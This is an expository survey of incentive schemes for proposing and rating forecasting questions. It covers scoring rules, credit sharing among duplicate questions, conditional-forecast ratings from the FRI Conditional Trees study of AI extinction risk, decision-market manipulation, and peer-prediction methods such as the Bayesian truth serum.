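This score is the improvement in readers' Brier scores. If readers move from p to p + Δ and the event's real probability is t, the expected score is 2Δ(t − p) − Δ², which is highest when they move exactly to t. On average, the writer earns nothing if the explanation moves readers twice as far as it should, and loses money if it moves them further. The writer therefore has a reason to tone down an exaggeration, whereas paying for belief movement would reward it.

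Karger and his co-authors designed the score for a tournament in which each of two teams tries to improve the other's forecasts. They want both teams to lose by rejecting a helpful explanation or accepting a harmful one. Otherwise a team could deny the other its reward by refusing to change its mind.

### A true claim without its context

Rewarding belief movement can go wrong even when evaluators update perfectly. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes an event with a prior probability of 10%. A claim raises the probability to 40% on its own, but only to 20% when combined with some context. For example, the claim might be that winter snowfall was low, and the context that the water authority has already arranged to buy water elsewhere. A seller who knows both can choose whether to reveal the context.

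Their calculation counts only the score if the event happens. On that basis the claim alone is worth log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits and the claim with its context log₂(0.2/0.1) = 1 bit. The KL divergence counts both outcomes:

- Claim alone: 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) = 0.449 bits.
- Claim with context: 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) = 0.064 bits.

Leaving out the context therefore multiplies the payment by seven rather than two. The seller knows that the real probability is 20%, so under accuracy gain they expect −0.068 bits from the claim alone and 0.064 bits from the full account.

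For evaluators who had heard only the claim, 40% was the right forecast. In the full version of the example, the context is unfavourable to the claim a third of the time and raises the probability to 50% the rest of the time. Evaluators could reason that a seller with favourable context would have revealed it, and treat silence as bad news, but only if they knew that the seller had the context.

Opening the scheme to a second proposer helps, because anyone who supplies the missing context moves the forecast from 40% to 20% and earns 0.132 bits. But under belief movement the first proposer keeps the 0.449 bits, so the sponsor pays a total of 0.581 bits for a net change from 10% to 20%. Two partners could plan this in advance. Under accuracy gain, the first proposer expects to lose 0.068 bits and the second to gain 0.132, which adds up to the 0.064 bits that the full account is worth. Accuracy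 gains always add up this way because the score after one answer is the starting point for the next.

Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's remedy for information markets is to let a buyer consult the market again about the information on offer before deciding whether to buy it. The buyer keeps what it learns for every later decision. They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well this way as under any other procedure that relies only on information it has bought. A sponsor could borrow the idea by inviting questions about a surprising answer before paying for it. (A later section discusses the reward they propose for training AI systems.)

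### Delay, luck and losses

Accuracy gain deals best with over-reaction and missing context, but it has three practical drawbacks. The first is delay. A sponsor can pay for rated value on the day a question arrives, and for belief movement or entropy reduction once Q is answered. To pay for accuracy gain, the sponsor has to wait until U resolves, which may take decades or never happen.

Accuracy gain also depends much more on luck than belief movement does. In the running example, if everyone's beliefs are correct, both measures average 0.097 bits. The standard deviation is 0.10 bits for belief movement and 0.53 bits for accuracy gain, more than five times the average. A sponsor would need about 30 such questions before a proposer's average accuracy gain was as large as its standard error.

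Finally, the proposer of a good question loses money in a quarter of cases, when the answer points one way and U turns out the other. The sponsor has to collect those losses, and many people won't join a scheme that might charge them. Payments based on entropy reduction can also be negative, while those based on rated value or belief movement cannot.

A flat bonus large enough to cover the worst loss would avoid charging anyone. In the example, the bonus would be 0.81 bits per question. The useful question would then earn 0.90 bits on average, but a question about a football match, whose answer changes nobody's forecast, would always earn 0.81. Ten such questions would earn about nine times as much as the useful one. The bonus doesn't change how much more a good question earns than a worthless one, but it makes worthless questions profitable.

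Replacing negative payments with zero removes the reward for questions that don't change anyone's forecast, but it rewards misleading questions. The Yes answer that should have left the probability of U at 30% would earn the proposer 0.3 bits on average, because the proposer would gain 1 bit when U happened and pay nothing when it didn't.

Setting losses against later earnings works better. A proposer with one question like the example has a 25% chance of a loss. After 100 such independent questions, the total averages 9.7 bits with a standard deviation of 5.3, so the chance of an overall loss is about 3%. The sponsor needs a deposit to cover early losses and has to stop people from abandoning a negative balance and starting again under another name.

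For a U that resolves within months, accuracy gain with a running balance is the best of the four triggers. For a U that takes much longer, belief movement is a reasonable substitute if the sponsor picks and tests the evaluators and invites others to supply missing context. Rated value is useful for deciding which questions to answer, but paying on rated value alone gives proposers no reason to care whether the answer turns out to matter.

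### Paying for the search

So far the proposer has already had a question, but usually someone has to search for one, and the reward must make the search worthwhile. Suppose a search costs $500 in time and has a one-in-five chance of finding a question as good as the example. To cover that cost, the sponsor must pay at least $500 / (0.2 × 0.097), or about $25,700 per bit. At that rate, the proposer receives about $7,100 for a Yes and $950 for a No under belief movement. Under accuracy gain, a proposer could lose more than $20,000 on a good question.

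*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) studies a closely related problem, in which a forecaster decides whether to pay for information about U before reporting a probability. The sponsor sets payments between zero and a fixed maximum, and wants to maximise how much more the forecaster expects to earn with the information than without it. Only this difference motivates research, so adding a constant to every payment costs the sponsor money without encouraging more research.

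They find that the best rule is V-shaped. The forecaster's expected pay is lowest when their belief equals the prior, and it rises in a straight line as their belief moves away in either direction. With a prior of 30% and a maximum payment of $1,000, the rule amounts to a choice between two bets. One pays $1,000 if U happens, and the other pays $429 if it doesn't. A forecaster who knows nothing new expects $300 from either. One who learns the answer to Q takes the first bet after a Yes, for an expected value of $600, and the second after a No, for $343. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the average is $407, so it is worth spending up to $107 to learn the answer. A Brier score with the same maximum would justify spending only $30. To apply the rule to a proposer, the sponsor can give the proposer the first bet if the evaluators move above 30% and the second if they move below it.

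This rule pays in proportion to absolute change from the prior, a measure that the previous section rejected for running totals. The measure is safe here because the sponsor pays only once, for change from a fixed starting point. But the rule can't distinguish a forecast of 40% from one of 90%, and proposers have no reason to continue after a first success. Once evaluators are at 60%, a further question that would move them to either 50% or 70% earns the proposer nothing more, because the better bet stays the same.

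In *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, Chen and Yu (2021) consider a sponsor that doesn't know how good the forecaster's information might be and wants to protect the incentive in the worst case. When the forecaster can keep refining the forecast indefinitely, familiar smooth rules are best. They show that the Brier score is optimal for a broad class of large-sample problems, and the logarithmic score for estimating a coin's bias from repeated flips. A sponsor that wants a single discovery should lean towards the V-shaped rule, and one that wants a long series of questions should lean towards a smooth rule.

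Never charging anyone also raises the amount the sponsor must pay in these bets. A forecaster who had learned nothing would still receive $300 of the $407 that the sponsor expects to pay. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) studies the lowest expected payment that still makes the research worthwhile when no payment can be negative. In this example, the expected payment under any such scheme is at least $407 for every $107 of research. Even someone who picks at random can expect to profit from any bet that never loses, so the sponsor has to limit who may enter.

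Charging for losses creates a different problem, because most people dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success. Under a version of the Brier score, an honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, while a report of 50% earns 75 either way. A cautious analyst reports 50%, even though an honest report would earn 81.25 on average.

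The same caution can also discourage people from proposing any questions. Suppose the sponsor pays $1,000 per bit of accuracy gain, and a proposer has the kind of utility function that Liu and Saona use, in which aversion to risk is the same at every level of wealth. If the proposer is only just willing to accept a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $585, then a question is worth proposing only if its answer might settle U completely. For any other question, the risk of a loss exactly cancels the expected gain.

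Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments so that the forecaster again does best by reporting honestly. With two possible outcomes, the best rule is still a pair of bets around the prior, but the sponsor must know how risk-averse the forecaster is. They also mention an older solution that doesn't require knowing this, which is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize rather than in money.

A sponsor may also have several ultimate questions and not know which a search will help with. Li and colleagues studied a similar case, in which students grade each other's work on several criteria. If the sponsor divides a fixed maximum payment among ten ultimate questions and the search helps with only one, the proposer has a tenth of the incentive. It is better to let the proposer choose, after the search, which ultimate question determines the whole payment.

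### Duplicates

When several people propose questions about the same U, the sponsor has to divide the credit. Conitzer (2009), in *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory*, gives an example with three contributors. The first two have the same information, the third has something different, and either piece alone raises the probability of an event to 70%. Together they raise it to 90%, and the event happens. Suppose that the prior was 50% and that each contributor proposed a question that revealed the information. The total accuracy gain is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits, and the sponsor could share it in several ways:

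| Proposer | Each judged alone | Order of arrival | Shapley share | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Second (duplicate) | 0.485 | 0 | 0.222 | 0 |
| Third | 0.485 | 0.363 | 0.404 | 0.363 |
| Total | 1.456 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.363 |

Judging each question alone means paying for the same information more than once, so a hundred copies of a question would cost a hundred times as much as one. Paying by order of arrival rewards each proposer for how much their question's answer improves the forecast produced by earlier answers, so a copy earns nothing. The Shapley share, a standard solution from cooperative game theory, averages what a proposer would earn over every possible order of arrival. Under both methods, the payments add up to exactly the total gain.

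The rule in the final column pays each proposer an amount equal to the accuracy that evaluators would lose without that proposer's question. The two duplicates earn nothing because each makes the other unnecessary. In Conitzer's model, this is the only one of these rules that gives contributors no reason to misreport or to add other people's information to their own, even if they know everything the others have reported.

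Shapley shares reward copying, although they seem fairest when two people have the same idea independently. Someone who sees the first proposer's question and resubmits it takes half of that proposer's credit. Proposers can also gain by copying their own questions. Without the duplicate, the first and third proposers would earn 0.424 bits each. The first proposer can raise their total to 0.444 bits by entering the question under two names, and the total approaches 0.485 bits with more names. A sponsor that uses Shapley shares should therefore merge identical questions before calculating the shares and credit whoever submitted earliest, unless the submissions were sealed.

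### Questions that are useful only together

Conitzer, and Chen and Waggoner, also discuss pairs of facts that are informative only when combined. Suppose U is whether two judges will vote the same way, and each judge votes independently with equal odds for either side. Learning one judge's vote leaves the probability that they agree at 50%, but learning both votes settles U, which is worth 1 bit. Computer scientists call this the XOR case, after the operation that tests whether two bits differ. Evaluators who rated the questions about each judge's vote separately would give both a value of zero, and a sponsor who relied on those ratings would answer neither.

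The exact case is rare, as Conitzer points out, but small departures from it make little difference. If one judge has a 51% chance of voting for a particular side, learning the other judge's vote earns 0.0003 bits. Milder forms are common. In Chen and Waggoner's example, a small gap between temperature and dew point is strong evidence about rain, though either measurement alone is weak evidence.

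Chen and Waggoner call pieces of information substitutes if each is worth less when the others are already known, and complements if each is worth more. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) uses simpler conditions, treating pieces of information as substitutes if they are independent of each other once the outcome of U is known, and as complements if they are independent before it is known. The two judges' votes are complements under these conditions because they are independent before the outcome is known.

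Whether facts are substitutes or complements determines when people reveal them. In a prediction market that pays traders for improving the forecast, Chen and Waggoner prove that traders with substitutes reveal them as early as possible, while traders with complements wait as long as possible. Their proof uses stronger versions of both definitions, which also cover partial disclosure. Paying proposers by order of arrival has the same effect. With duplicates, the first to submit gets the whole payment, so proposers hurry. With the two judges, the first answer earns nothing and the second earns 1 bit, so each proposer waits for the other. Changing the scoring rule may not prevent this, because Chen and Waggoner show that for some sets of facts, no scoring rule makes them substitutes.

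Shapley shares remove the reason to wait in this case, because each proposer receives half a bit regardless of who went first. They also correct the unfairness of threshold payments in the previous section's flood example, where two equally useful answers earned 0 and 0.13 times the stake. Each proposer would now receive 0.065 times the stake. Paying each proposer for the information that would be lost without their question would be a mistake when the questions are complements. Removing either judge's vote loses the whole bit, so the sponsor would pay 2 bits for 1 bit of information, and a proposer using two names could collect both payments.

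Shapley shares require forecasts of what evaluators would believe after seeing every possible subset of the answers, which means 1,024 forecasts for ten questions. Conitzer proves that these forecasts can follow almost any pattern, so the sponsor can't generally deduce some of them from the others. The sponsor can instead average over a random sample of orders of the questions, but evaluators who have seen all the answers can't easily forecast as if they had seen only three. Paying by order of arrival is more practical for most questions, with Shapley shares kept for small groups of questions that proposers or evaluators have marked as belonging together.

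Complements also make it harder to choose which questions to answer on a limited budget. When questions are substitutes, Chen and Waggoner show that a fast algorithm can find a selection worth at least 63% of the best one. In general, no algorithm can offer such a guarantee without checking an enormous number of combinations, so the sponsor must rely on proposers to identify which questions belong together.

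Conitzer ends with a practical design that has two groups, much like the proposers and evaluators here. "Information agents" know something relevant but may be unable to turn it into a probability. "Probability agents" can judge what a piece of news implies but may have no news of their own. The information agents report one at a time, in ordinary language, and after each report every probability agent may adjust a shared forecast. When the event resolves, each information agent is paid for how much the forecast improved after their report, and each probability agent for how much their own adjustments improved it. To use this design for questions, the sponsor needs to add a step in which a resolver answers each question before the forecast moves. Answering costs money, so a sponsor with hundreds of candidate questions can afford to answer only a few and needs some way to judge them beforehand.

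## Rating questions in advance with conditional forecasts

Evaluators can rate a question before anyone answers it by stating what they would believe after each possible answer. Each statement is a conditional forecast, meaning a probability for U given a particular answer to Q. The largest test of this approach is *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study that applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

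### From an ultimate question to a rating

The steps below largely follow FRI's, with the numbers of the running example.

1. Fix U so precisely that people could not later disagree about whether it happened. FRI counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause.
2. Collect candidate questions. FRI's staff asked people in one-hour interviews for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change their probability of U.
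3. Write resolution criteria. One interviewee imagined AI locking many people out of some important administrative domain, followed by a feeble response. The staff turned this into five measurable conditions, any of which would count. One was AI systems cutting off 1% of a country's people from their financial assets for a year. The feeble response dropped out of the criteria.
4. Ask each evaluator for P(U), P(Q), P(U if Yes) and P(U if No): here 30%, 25%, 60% and 20%.
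5. Check that the four numbers cohere: P(U) must equal P(Q) × P(U if Yes) + (1 − P(Q)) × P(U if No).
6. Calculate the VOI for each evaluator, here 0.097 bits.
7. Combine the evaluators' results and rank the questions.

FRI's survey left out P(U if No) because it can be calculated from the other three forecasts: (0.30 − 0.25 × 0.60) / 0.75 = 20%. This saves effort but loses most of the check in step 5. The survey could catch only forecasts in which P(Q) × P(U if Yes) exceeded P(U). For example, forecasts of 30% for U, 50% for Q and 70% for U if Yes fail this test, because the Yes branch alone contributes 35%. When a forecast failed, the survey asked the forecaster to revise it. Even skilled forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers.

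If an evaluator's P(U) doesn't match the value implied by their conditional forecasts, the sponsor should have them correct it to that value before calculating the VOI. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead recommends leaving such mismatches in the VOI formula, because a question that changes someone's mind just by coming up must be informative. That may be true, but it's no reason to pay for the answer. The paper describes a forecaster who starts at 10% for U, thinks through a related question, and finds that the conditional forecasts imply 13%. Suppose this forecaster would be at 13% after either a Yes or a No. The answer is then worthless, yet the average KL divergence from the original 10% is 0.007 bits, or 1.4% of the forecaster's uncertainty about U, which would have put the question among FRI's top five.

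The 1.4% is an example of the measure FRI used for its main results, the percentage of maximum VOI:

percentage of maximum = VOI / H(P(U)).

The denominator is the entropy of U, which is the information an answer would provide if it settled U completely. The running example scores 0.097 / 0.881 = 11%. FRI needed the adjustment because its two groups of raters disagreed widely, with superforecasters giving extinction an average probability of 0.25% and experts giving it 16.8%. At those probabilities, the most that anyone could learn is 0.025 bits and 0.65 bits respectively, so an average in bits over both groups would mostly reflect the experts. Percentages are suitable for ranking questions, but bits are safer for setting payments, because a question that removes a quarter of a very small uncertainty still provides very little information.

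### Averaging the evaluators

In step 7, the sponsor can calculate each evaluator's VOI and average the results, as FRI did, or average the forecasts first and calculate one VOI from them. The two methods can give different results. Suppose two evaluators both give U a 30% chance and a Yes to Q a 25% chance. One would raise the forecast for U to 60% after a Yes and lower it to 20% after a No. The other would lower it to 0% after a Yes and raise it to 40% after a No. Each expects to learn a lot, but their average forecast stays at 30% whatever the answer, so its VOI is zero. In a second case, the evaluators agree that U would be 60% likely after a Yes and 20% after a No, but one gives a Yes a 10% chance and the other 90%. Each is fairly sure of the answer already, but their average forecast gives a Yes a 50% chance, so averaging the forecasts first produces a higher VOI.

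| Evaluators disagree about | Average of the two VOIs (bits) | VOI of the average forecast (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| What the answer would mean | 0.125 | 0 |
| What the answer will be | 0.046 | 0.125 |

The right-hand column is the relevant one if the sponsor will act on the panel's average forecast or pay when that average moves. The left-hand column shows how much individual evaluators expect to learn. If the gap between the two is large, the question is worth a closer look before the sponsor discards it. In FRI's study, if there were no aligned human-level AI by 2070, superforecasters would on average have lowered their estimates of extinction risk to 0.8 times the starting value, while experts would have raised theirs to 1.5 times. Questions like this may show where two camps disagree. FRI measured that separately as "value of discrimination", which a later section covers.

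### What the conditional trees study found

FRI ran the study from May 2022 to October 2023. Its staff interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters, and offered $1,000 to any interviewee whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions. This tied a small payment to the rated value of proposers' questions, but the study had no comparison group without a prize.

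The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the extinction risk, first spent about a minute on each question. FRI then asked them to spend about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Including a later supplement, which seven of the eight completed, they rated 13 of the interview questions and 10 popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. FRI chose the platform questions mainly by how many people had forecast or traded on them. The table gives some of the scores.

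| Question | Origin | Percentage of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the response barely reduces the risk | Interview | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel or similar by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 1.68% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI system by 2050 after it seeks power | Interview | 1.59% |
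| OpenAI announces by mid-2027 that it has solved superintelligence alignment | Platform | 0.28% |
| An AI passes a strict Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% |
| A language model beats a top chess grandmaster by 2028 | Platform | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions due to resolve by about 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). As McCaslin and colleagues point out, popular platform questions are often important in themselves, and nobody chose them as indicators of something else.

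The ninefold figure is less solid than its p-value suggests, partly because of a single rater. The second question in the table averaged 3.55% mostly because it scored 25% for one person. That rater gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the rater's total risk therefore came from scenarios in which the event happened (0.5% × 10% = 0.05%), which makes it a very good indicator for that person. The question's average score among the other seven raters was about 0.5%. Without the one extreme answer, the average for the 2030 interview questions falls from 1.2% to 0.8%, still more than six times the platform average. The top question also depended on a single strong opinion. FRI dropped it after the quick round, which ranked questions by the median, but it came first once FRI ranked by the mean.

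The ratings were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between raters' quick scores and their careful scores two months later was 0.03. The revenue question scored zero on every rater's quick forecasts, then finished second among the 2030 questions in the careful round. Some of the change came from more careful thought and some from revised wording, but a sponsor would have paid quite different proposers depending on which round it used.

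The comparison favoured the interviews in one respect, because most of the 13 interview questions had already done well in the quick round or in a similar exercise with stand-ins for the experts, while the platform questions had only been popular. FRI had collected 265 platform questions and could have screened those for VOI too. Two interview questions picked at random from the bottom half scored 0.26% and 0.02%, much like the platform questions. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the advantage came from interviewing experts and how much from screening, although the screening may not have helped much, since it predicted later scores so poorly.

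Eleven experts rated smaller sets of questions, with four to six answers to each. They saw only two platform questions. One of these, on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040, came third of 13 with a score of 4.19%. FRI had asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views well to predict which questions the experts would find useful. For the 2030 questions, these predictions were negatively correlated with the experts' ratings. A sponsor that wants to know what would change a group's mind should therefore ask its members directly.

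All these scores describe how far raters expected to change their minds, mostly as of July 2023. FRI suggests surveying them again once questions begin to resolve in 2030. When seven of the superforecasters did a further exercise in early 2024, two had already roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, and the group's average was 0.94%. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the top indicators to public forecasting, together with conditional versions of U. The chance of the power-seeking indicator was 66% on Manifold's thinly traded market *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, compared with the superforecasters' 38%.

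The wording of the criteria may matter more than the passing of time. In FRI's summary of one question, developers or experts find, after a costly incident, that a leading laboratory's AI behaved deceptively. Under the full criteria, a top laboratory only has to report publicly that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively, so a paragraph in its own safety report could resolve the question without any incident. Raters who had the summary in mind would have forecast a much rarer and more alarming event.

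The early 2024 exercise also considered four top questions together, since rating questions separately misses their combined effect. The superforecasters gave a probability for each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and a probability of extinction in each case. Their average probability of extinction would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four risk-increasing events occurred, and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. As with Shapley shares, this method is practical only for a handful of questions.

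Even without combinations, the main drawback is the amount of work. At 20 minutes per question, careful ratings of all 75 would have taken each evaluator 25 hours, on top of the interviews and the drafting. Experts were happy to suggest questions but much less keen to rate them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend turning only one or two ideas per interview into full questions, and possibly using language models or paid crowds to generate and filter them. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* reports an encouraging but very small trial at a 2023 session, where half the participants wrote questions and the other half rated them without knowing their origin. Questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored higher on average than the human ones.

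### The Evidence Ratio and rare events

Karger and colleagues had proposed a different rating two years earlier. Their Evidence Ratio uses the same conditional forecasts but rewards agreement among evaluators:

Evidence Ratio = |mean P(U if Yes) − mean P(U if No)| / (ε + average standard deviation).

The standard deviation measures how much evaluators disagree after a given answer, averaged over the two answers, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A question scores well if evaluators expect different futures depending on its answer and agree on what each answer would mean. The formula resembles a t-ratio, the statistic for testing whether two averages differ.

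The formula has no term for the probability of a Yes, although Karger and colleagues recognize in a footnote that it matters. They compare a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, with a probability below 0.001%, to naval skirmishes in the South China Sea, at 1% to 10%, and advise question writers to aim between these extremes. The table adds illustrative forecasts for a U that evaluators put at 1%, such as a nuclear war that threatens human survival.

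| | Attack on Tokyo | Naval skirmish |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a Yes | 0.001% | 5% |
| Mean P(U if Yes) | 20% | 2% |
| Mean P(U if No) | 1% | 0.95% |
| Average standard deviation | 2.75 points | 0.75 points |
| Evidence Ratio | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| VOI (bits) | 0.000006 | 0.0003 |

The attack scores far higher than the skirmish on the Evidence Ratio, but the skirmish is nearly 50 times as valuable by VOI. A sponsor that paid by the Evidence Ratio would receive dramatic questions whose answer is almost always No. FRI's interviewees already tended towards dramatic, unlikely events, even with the 10% minimum.

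Unanimity causes another problem. If every evaluator would move from 30% to 31%, the standard deviation is zero and the denominator is just ε. With ε at 0.1 points, the ratio is 10, higher than for the attack on Tokyo. The most useful part of the ratio is its denominator, which shows disagreement that an average VOI hides. A sponsor could rank questions by VOI and use the spread of the conditional forecasts to decide which ratings need discussion.

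### Paying evaluators when most questions go unanswered

FRI paid its raters a fixed sum for completing the survey, so they had no financial reason to misreport, but none to try hard either. Paying them by a proper score would reward effort. This works for questions about public events, which get an answer whatever their rating. It fails when someone has to investigate to find the answer, for instance by running an experiment or commissioning a snow survey, because the sponsor investigates only the questions with the highest ratings and never learns the answers to the others. Evaluators can then give any forecast they like without penalty, as long as it keeps the question from being investigated.

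The same difficulty arises in decision markets, where traders forecast the result of each possible action before the organiser chooses one. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that trades on the rejected actions become void. It credits Othman and Sandholm with proving in 2010 that experts can benefit from manipulating such markets.

Suppose a sponsor can afford to investigate only one of two questions and chooses between them using a single evaluator's rating. The first is the running example. The second has only a 2% chance of a Yes, which would also raise the probability of U from 30% to 60%, while a No would lower it to 29.4%. Its VOI is 0.006 bits, compared with 0.097 for the first. The sponsor pays the evaluator $200 minus $100 times the sum of two Brier penalties, one for the forecast of Q and one for the forecast of U given Q's answer.

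An evaluator who forecasts honestly expects $163 if the sponsor investigates the first question and $177 if it investigates the second, because the second question's answer is almost certainly No and therefore easy to predict. To steer the sponsor to the second question, the evaluator falsely claims that the first question's answer would leave U at 30% either way. The first question's rating drops to zero, the sponsor investigates the nearly worthless second question, and nobody tests the forecast.

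Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, work out when experts have an incentive to report their true beliefs about every option. The remedy has two parts. The sponsor draws the question to investigate at random, giving each some chance, though it can strongly favour the best. It then divides the evaluator's payment by the chance that the chosen question had. If question k has probability φₖ and would normally earn the score Sₖ, the expected payment is

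Σ φₖ × (Sₖ / φₖ) = Σ Sₖ.

The probabilities of investigation cancel, so an evaluator gains nothing by influencing them and does best by forecasting every question honestly. In the example, suppose the sponsor has a 90% chance of investigating the higher-rated question and a 10% chance of investigating the other.

| Rule | Expected pay for honesty | Expected pay for the false rating |
|---|---|---|
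| Always investigate the higher-rated question | $163 | $177 |
| 90% and 10%, ordinary payments | $165 | $176 |
| 90% and 10%, payments divided by the probability | $340 | $337 |

Randomising alone hardly helps, because the evaluator can still steer the sponsor towards the easy question most of the time. With the division, the false rating costs the evaluator $3 on average. The total payment is higher because it now covers both questions, but the sponsor can halve all the payments without changing the incentive.

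*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises the general theorem, which Chen and co-authors proved in 2011: a decision market that bases its choice on the reported beliefs is strictly proper if and only if every option has a non-zero chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), evaluators don't need to know the chances in advance, as long as they trust the organiser not to set any of them to zero.

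Randomising to keep the evaluator honest means that, in one case out of ten, the sponsor spends its budget on the worse question, which lowers the expected information by about 9%. The evaluator's payment also varies widely, from about $181 if the sponsor draws the first question to $1,772 if it draws the second. Reducing the chance of drawing the worse question from 10% to 1% would waste less of the budget but multiply the rare payment by ten. With 75 candidates and a 10% chance shared among the 74 lower-rated ones, the sponsor would have to multiply the payment for any of those by 740. Randomised investigation is therefore practical for a shortlist of perhaps five or ten questions, after a cheaper round has removed the rest.

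There are two ways to avoid the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* shows that a fixed decision rule can still be strictly proper, under some technical conditions, if evaluators report at the same time and without seeing one another's forecasts. No evaluator can then be sure which option will win, so any forecast might count. This protection weakens if evaluators can guess the ranking or talk to each other, and it doesn't exist with a single evaluator.

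*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) instead has experts forecast an observable stand-in for the consequences of each option, so their scores don't depend on which option is chosen. For candidate questions, the stand-in could be a quick pilot study of each question or another panel's forecasts. The second approach is used in reciprocal scoring, where each group earns money by predicting the other's answers. Either stand-in would let the sponsor always investigate the best-rated question, but the ratings would be unreliable if the stand-in poorly reflected the consequences of investigating each question.

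## Paying evaluators honestly when the answer comes late or never

A proper score can reward an honest conditional forecast only after U resolves. The superforecasters who rated questions about human extinction by 2100 would have to wait more than 70 years for their pay. If evaluators are asked directly "was this a good question?", no future event will supply the answer. Peer prediction instead has several evaluators judge the same question and pays each of them according to how their report relates to the others' reports.

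### Two evaluators and no answer key

Suppose one candidate question in five is valuable. An evaluator who studies a valuable question finds it valuable 60% of the time, and one who studies a poor question finds it valuable 10% of the time. Two evaluators, Ines and Tom, study the same question separately. When Ines finds it valuable, she has a 60% chance of being right, and Tom has a 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% chance of finding it valuable too. When she finds it poor, Tom has a 15% chance of finding it valuable.

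The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays two evaluators, Ines and Tom, when their reports match. If each gets $100 for a match and Ines finds the question valuable, she is probably right, but Tom has probably missed what she saw. She therefore expects $40 for honestly calling it valuable, $20 less than for calling it poor.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) corrects this by turning each report into a forecast of whether Tom will say "valuable". The sponsor treats a report of "valuable" from Ines as a 40% forecast and a report of "poor" as a 15% forecast, then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against Tom's report. The table shows Ines's expected pay under both rules, where the scored forecast pays $100 minus $100 times the Brier penalty. The first four columns of figures assume that Tom is honest.

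| Rule | Finds it valuable, says so | Finds it valuable, calls it poor | Finds it poor, says so | Finds it poor, calls it valuable | Both always say "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | $40 | $60 | $85 | $15 | $100 |
| Scored forecast | $76 | $70 | $87 | $81 | $98 |

When forecasts are scored, Ines earns the most by reporting honestly, whatever she thinks of the question. Miller and his co-authors prove that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof requires that the evaluators have the same prior beliefs and that Ines's impression help predict what Tom will report. The sponsor also has to know the 40% and the 15% in advance.

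The last column shows the main weakness. Honest evaluators average $85, but two evaluators who call every question poor earn $98 without reading any of them. Neither can earn more by changing strategy alone, so this is also an equilibrium. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the general point that honesty is one equilibrium among many, and that uninformative ones can pay at least as well. Question ratings are especially vulnerable to this because most candidate questions are poor, so evaluators can settle on "poor" without speaking to each other.

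### Asking evaluators what the others will say

The sponsor can avoid having to know the odds by asking the evaluators for them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, has each person give an answer and also predict how common each answer will be. An answer earns

log₂(actual share of the panel giving it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric one, and the predictions earn a separate score for accuracy. The answers that pay are therefore the ones that turn out more common than people expected, not the most common ones.

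On a large honest panel, 60% of evaluators would call a valuable question valuable, but on average they would predict that only 27% would. Saying "valuable" would then earn 1.15 bits. If the question were poor, 10% would call it valuable and the average prediction would be 17%, so saying "valuable" would lose 0.73 bits. If Ines finds the question valuable, she expects to earn 0.40 bits for saying so and to lose 0.42 for calling it poor, even though she expects only 40% of the panel to agree with her. Her own impression is evidence that the question is good. Evaluators who missed its value lack that evidence, so they underestimate how many people share her view.

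Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) report in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* that Prelec proved honesty is an equilibrium, with total payments at least as high as in any other, if the panel is infinitely large and shares a common prior. Later designs avoid the need for an infinite panel, which they consider the method's biggest limitation, and work with small groups. One of their own pays strictly more for honesty than for any other symmetric equilibrium when the group has more than six people. Panel size matters here because the conditional trees study had only eight superforecasters, so one person's vote would change an answer's share by 12.5 points.

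The method has some experimental support. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list where a third of the items were invented. The scores heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and paying by score made answers more truthful. But the tests are weaker evidence about whether the method would make evaluators do the work of judging a question, because people already know whether they recognise a brand.

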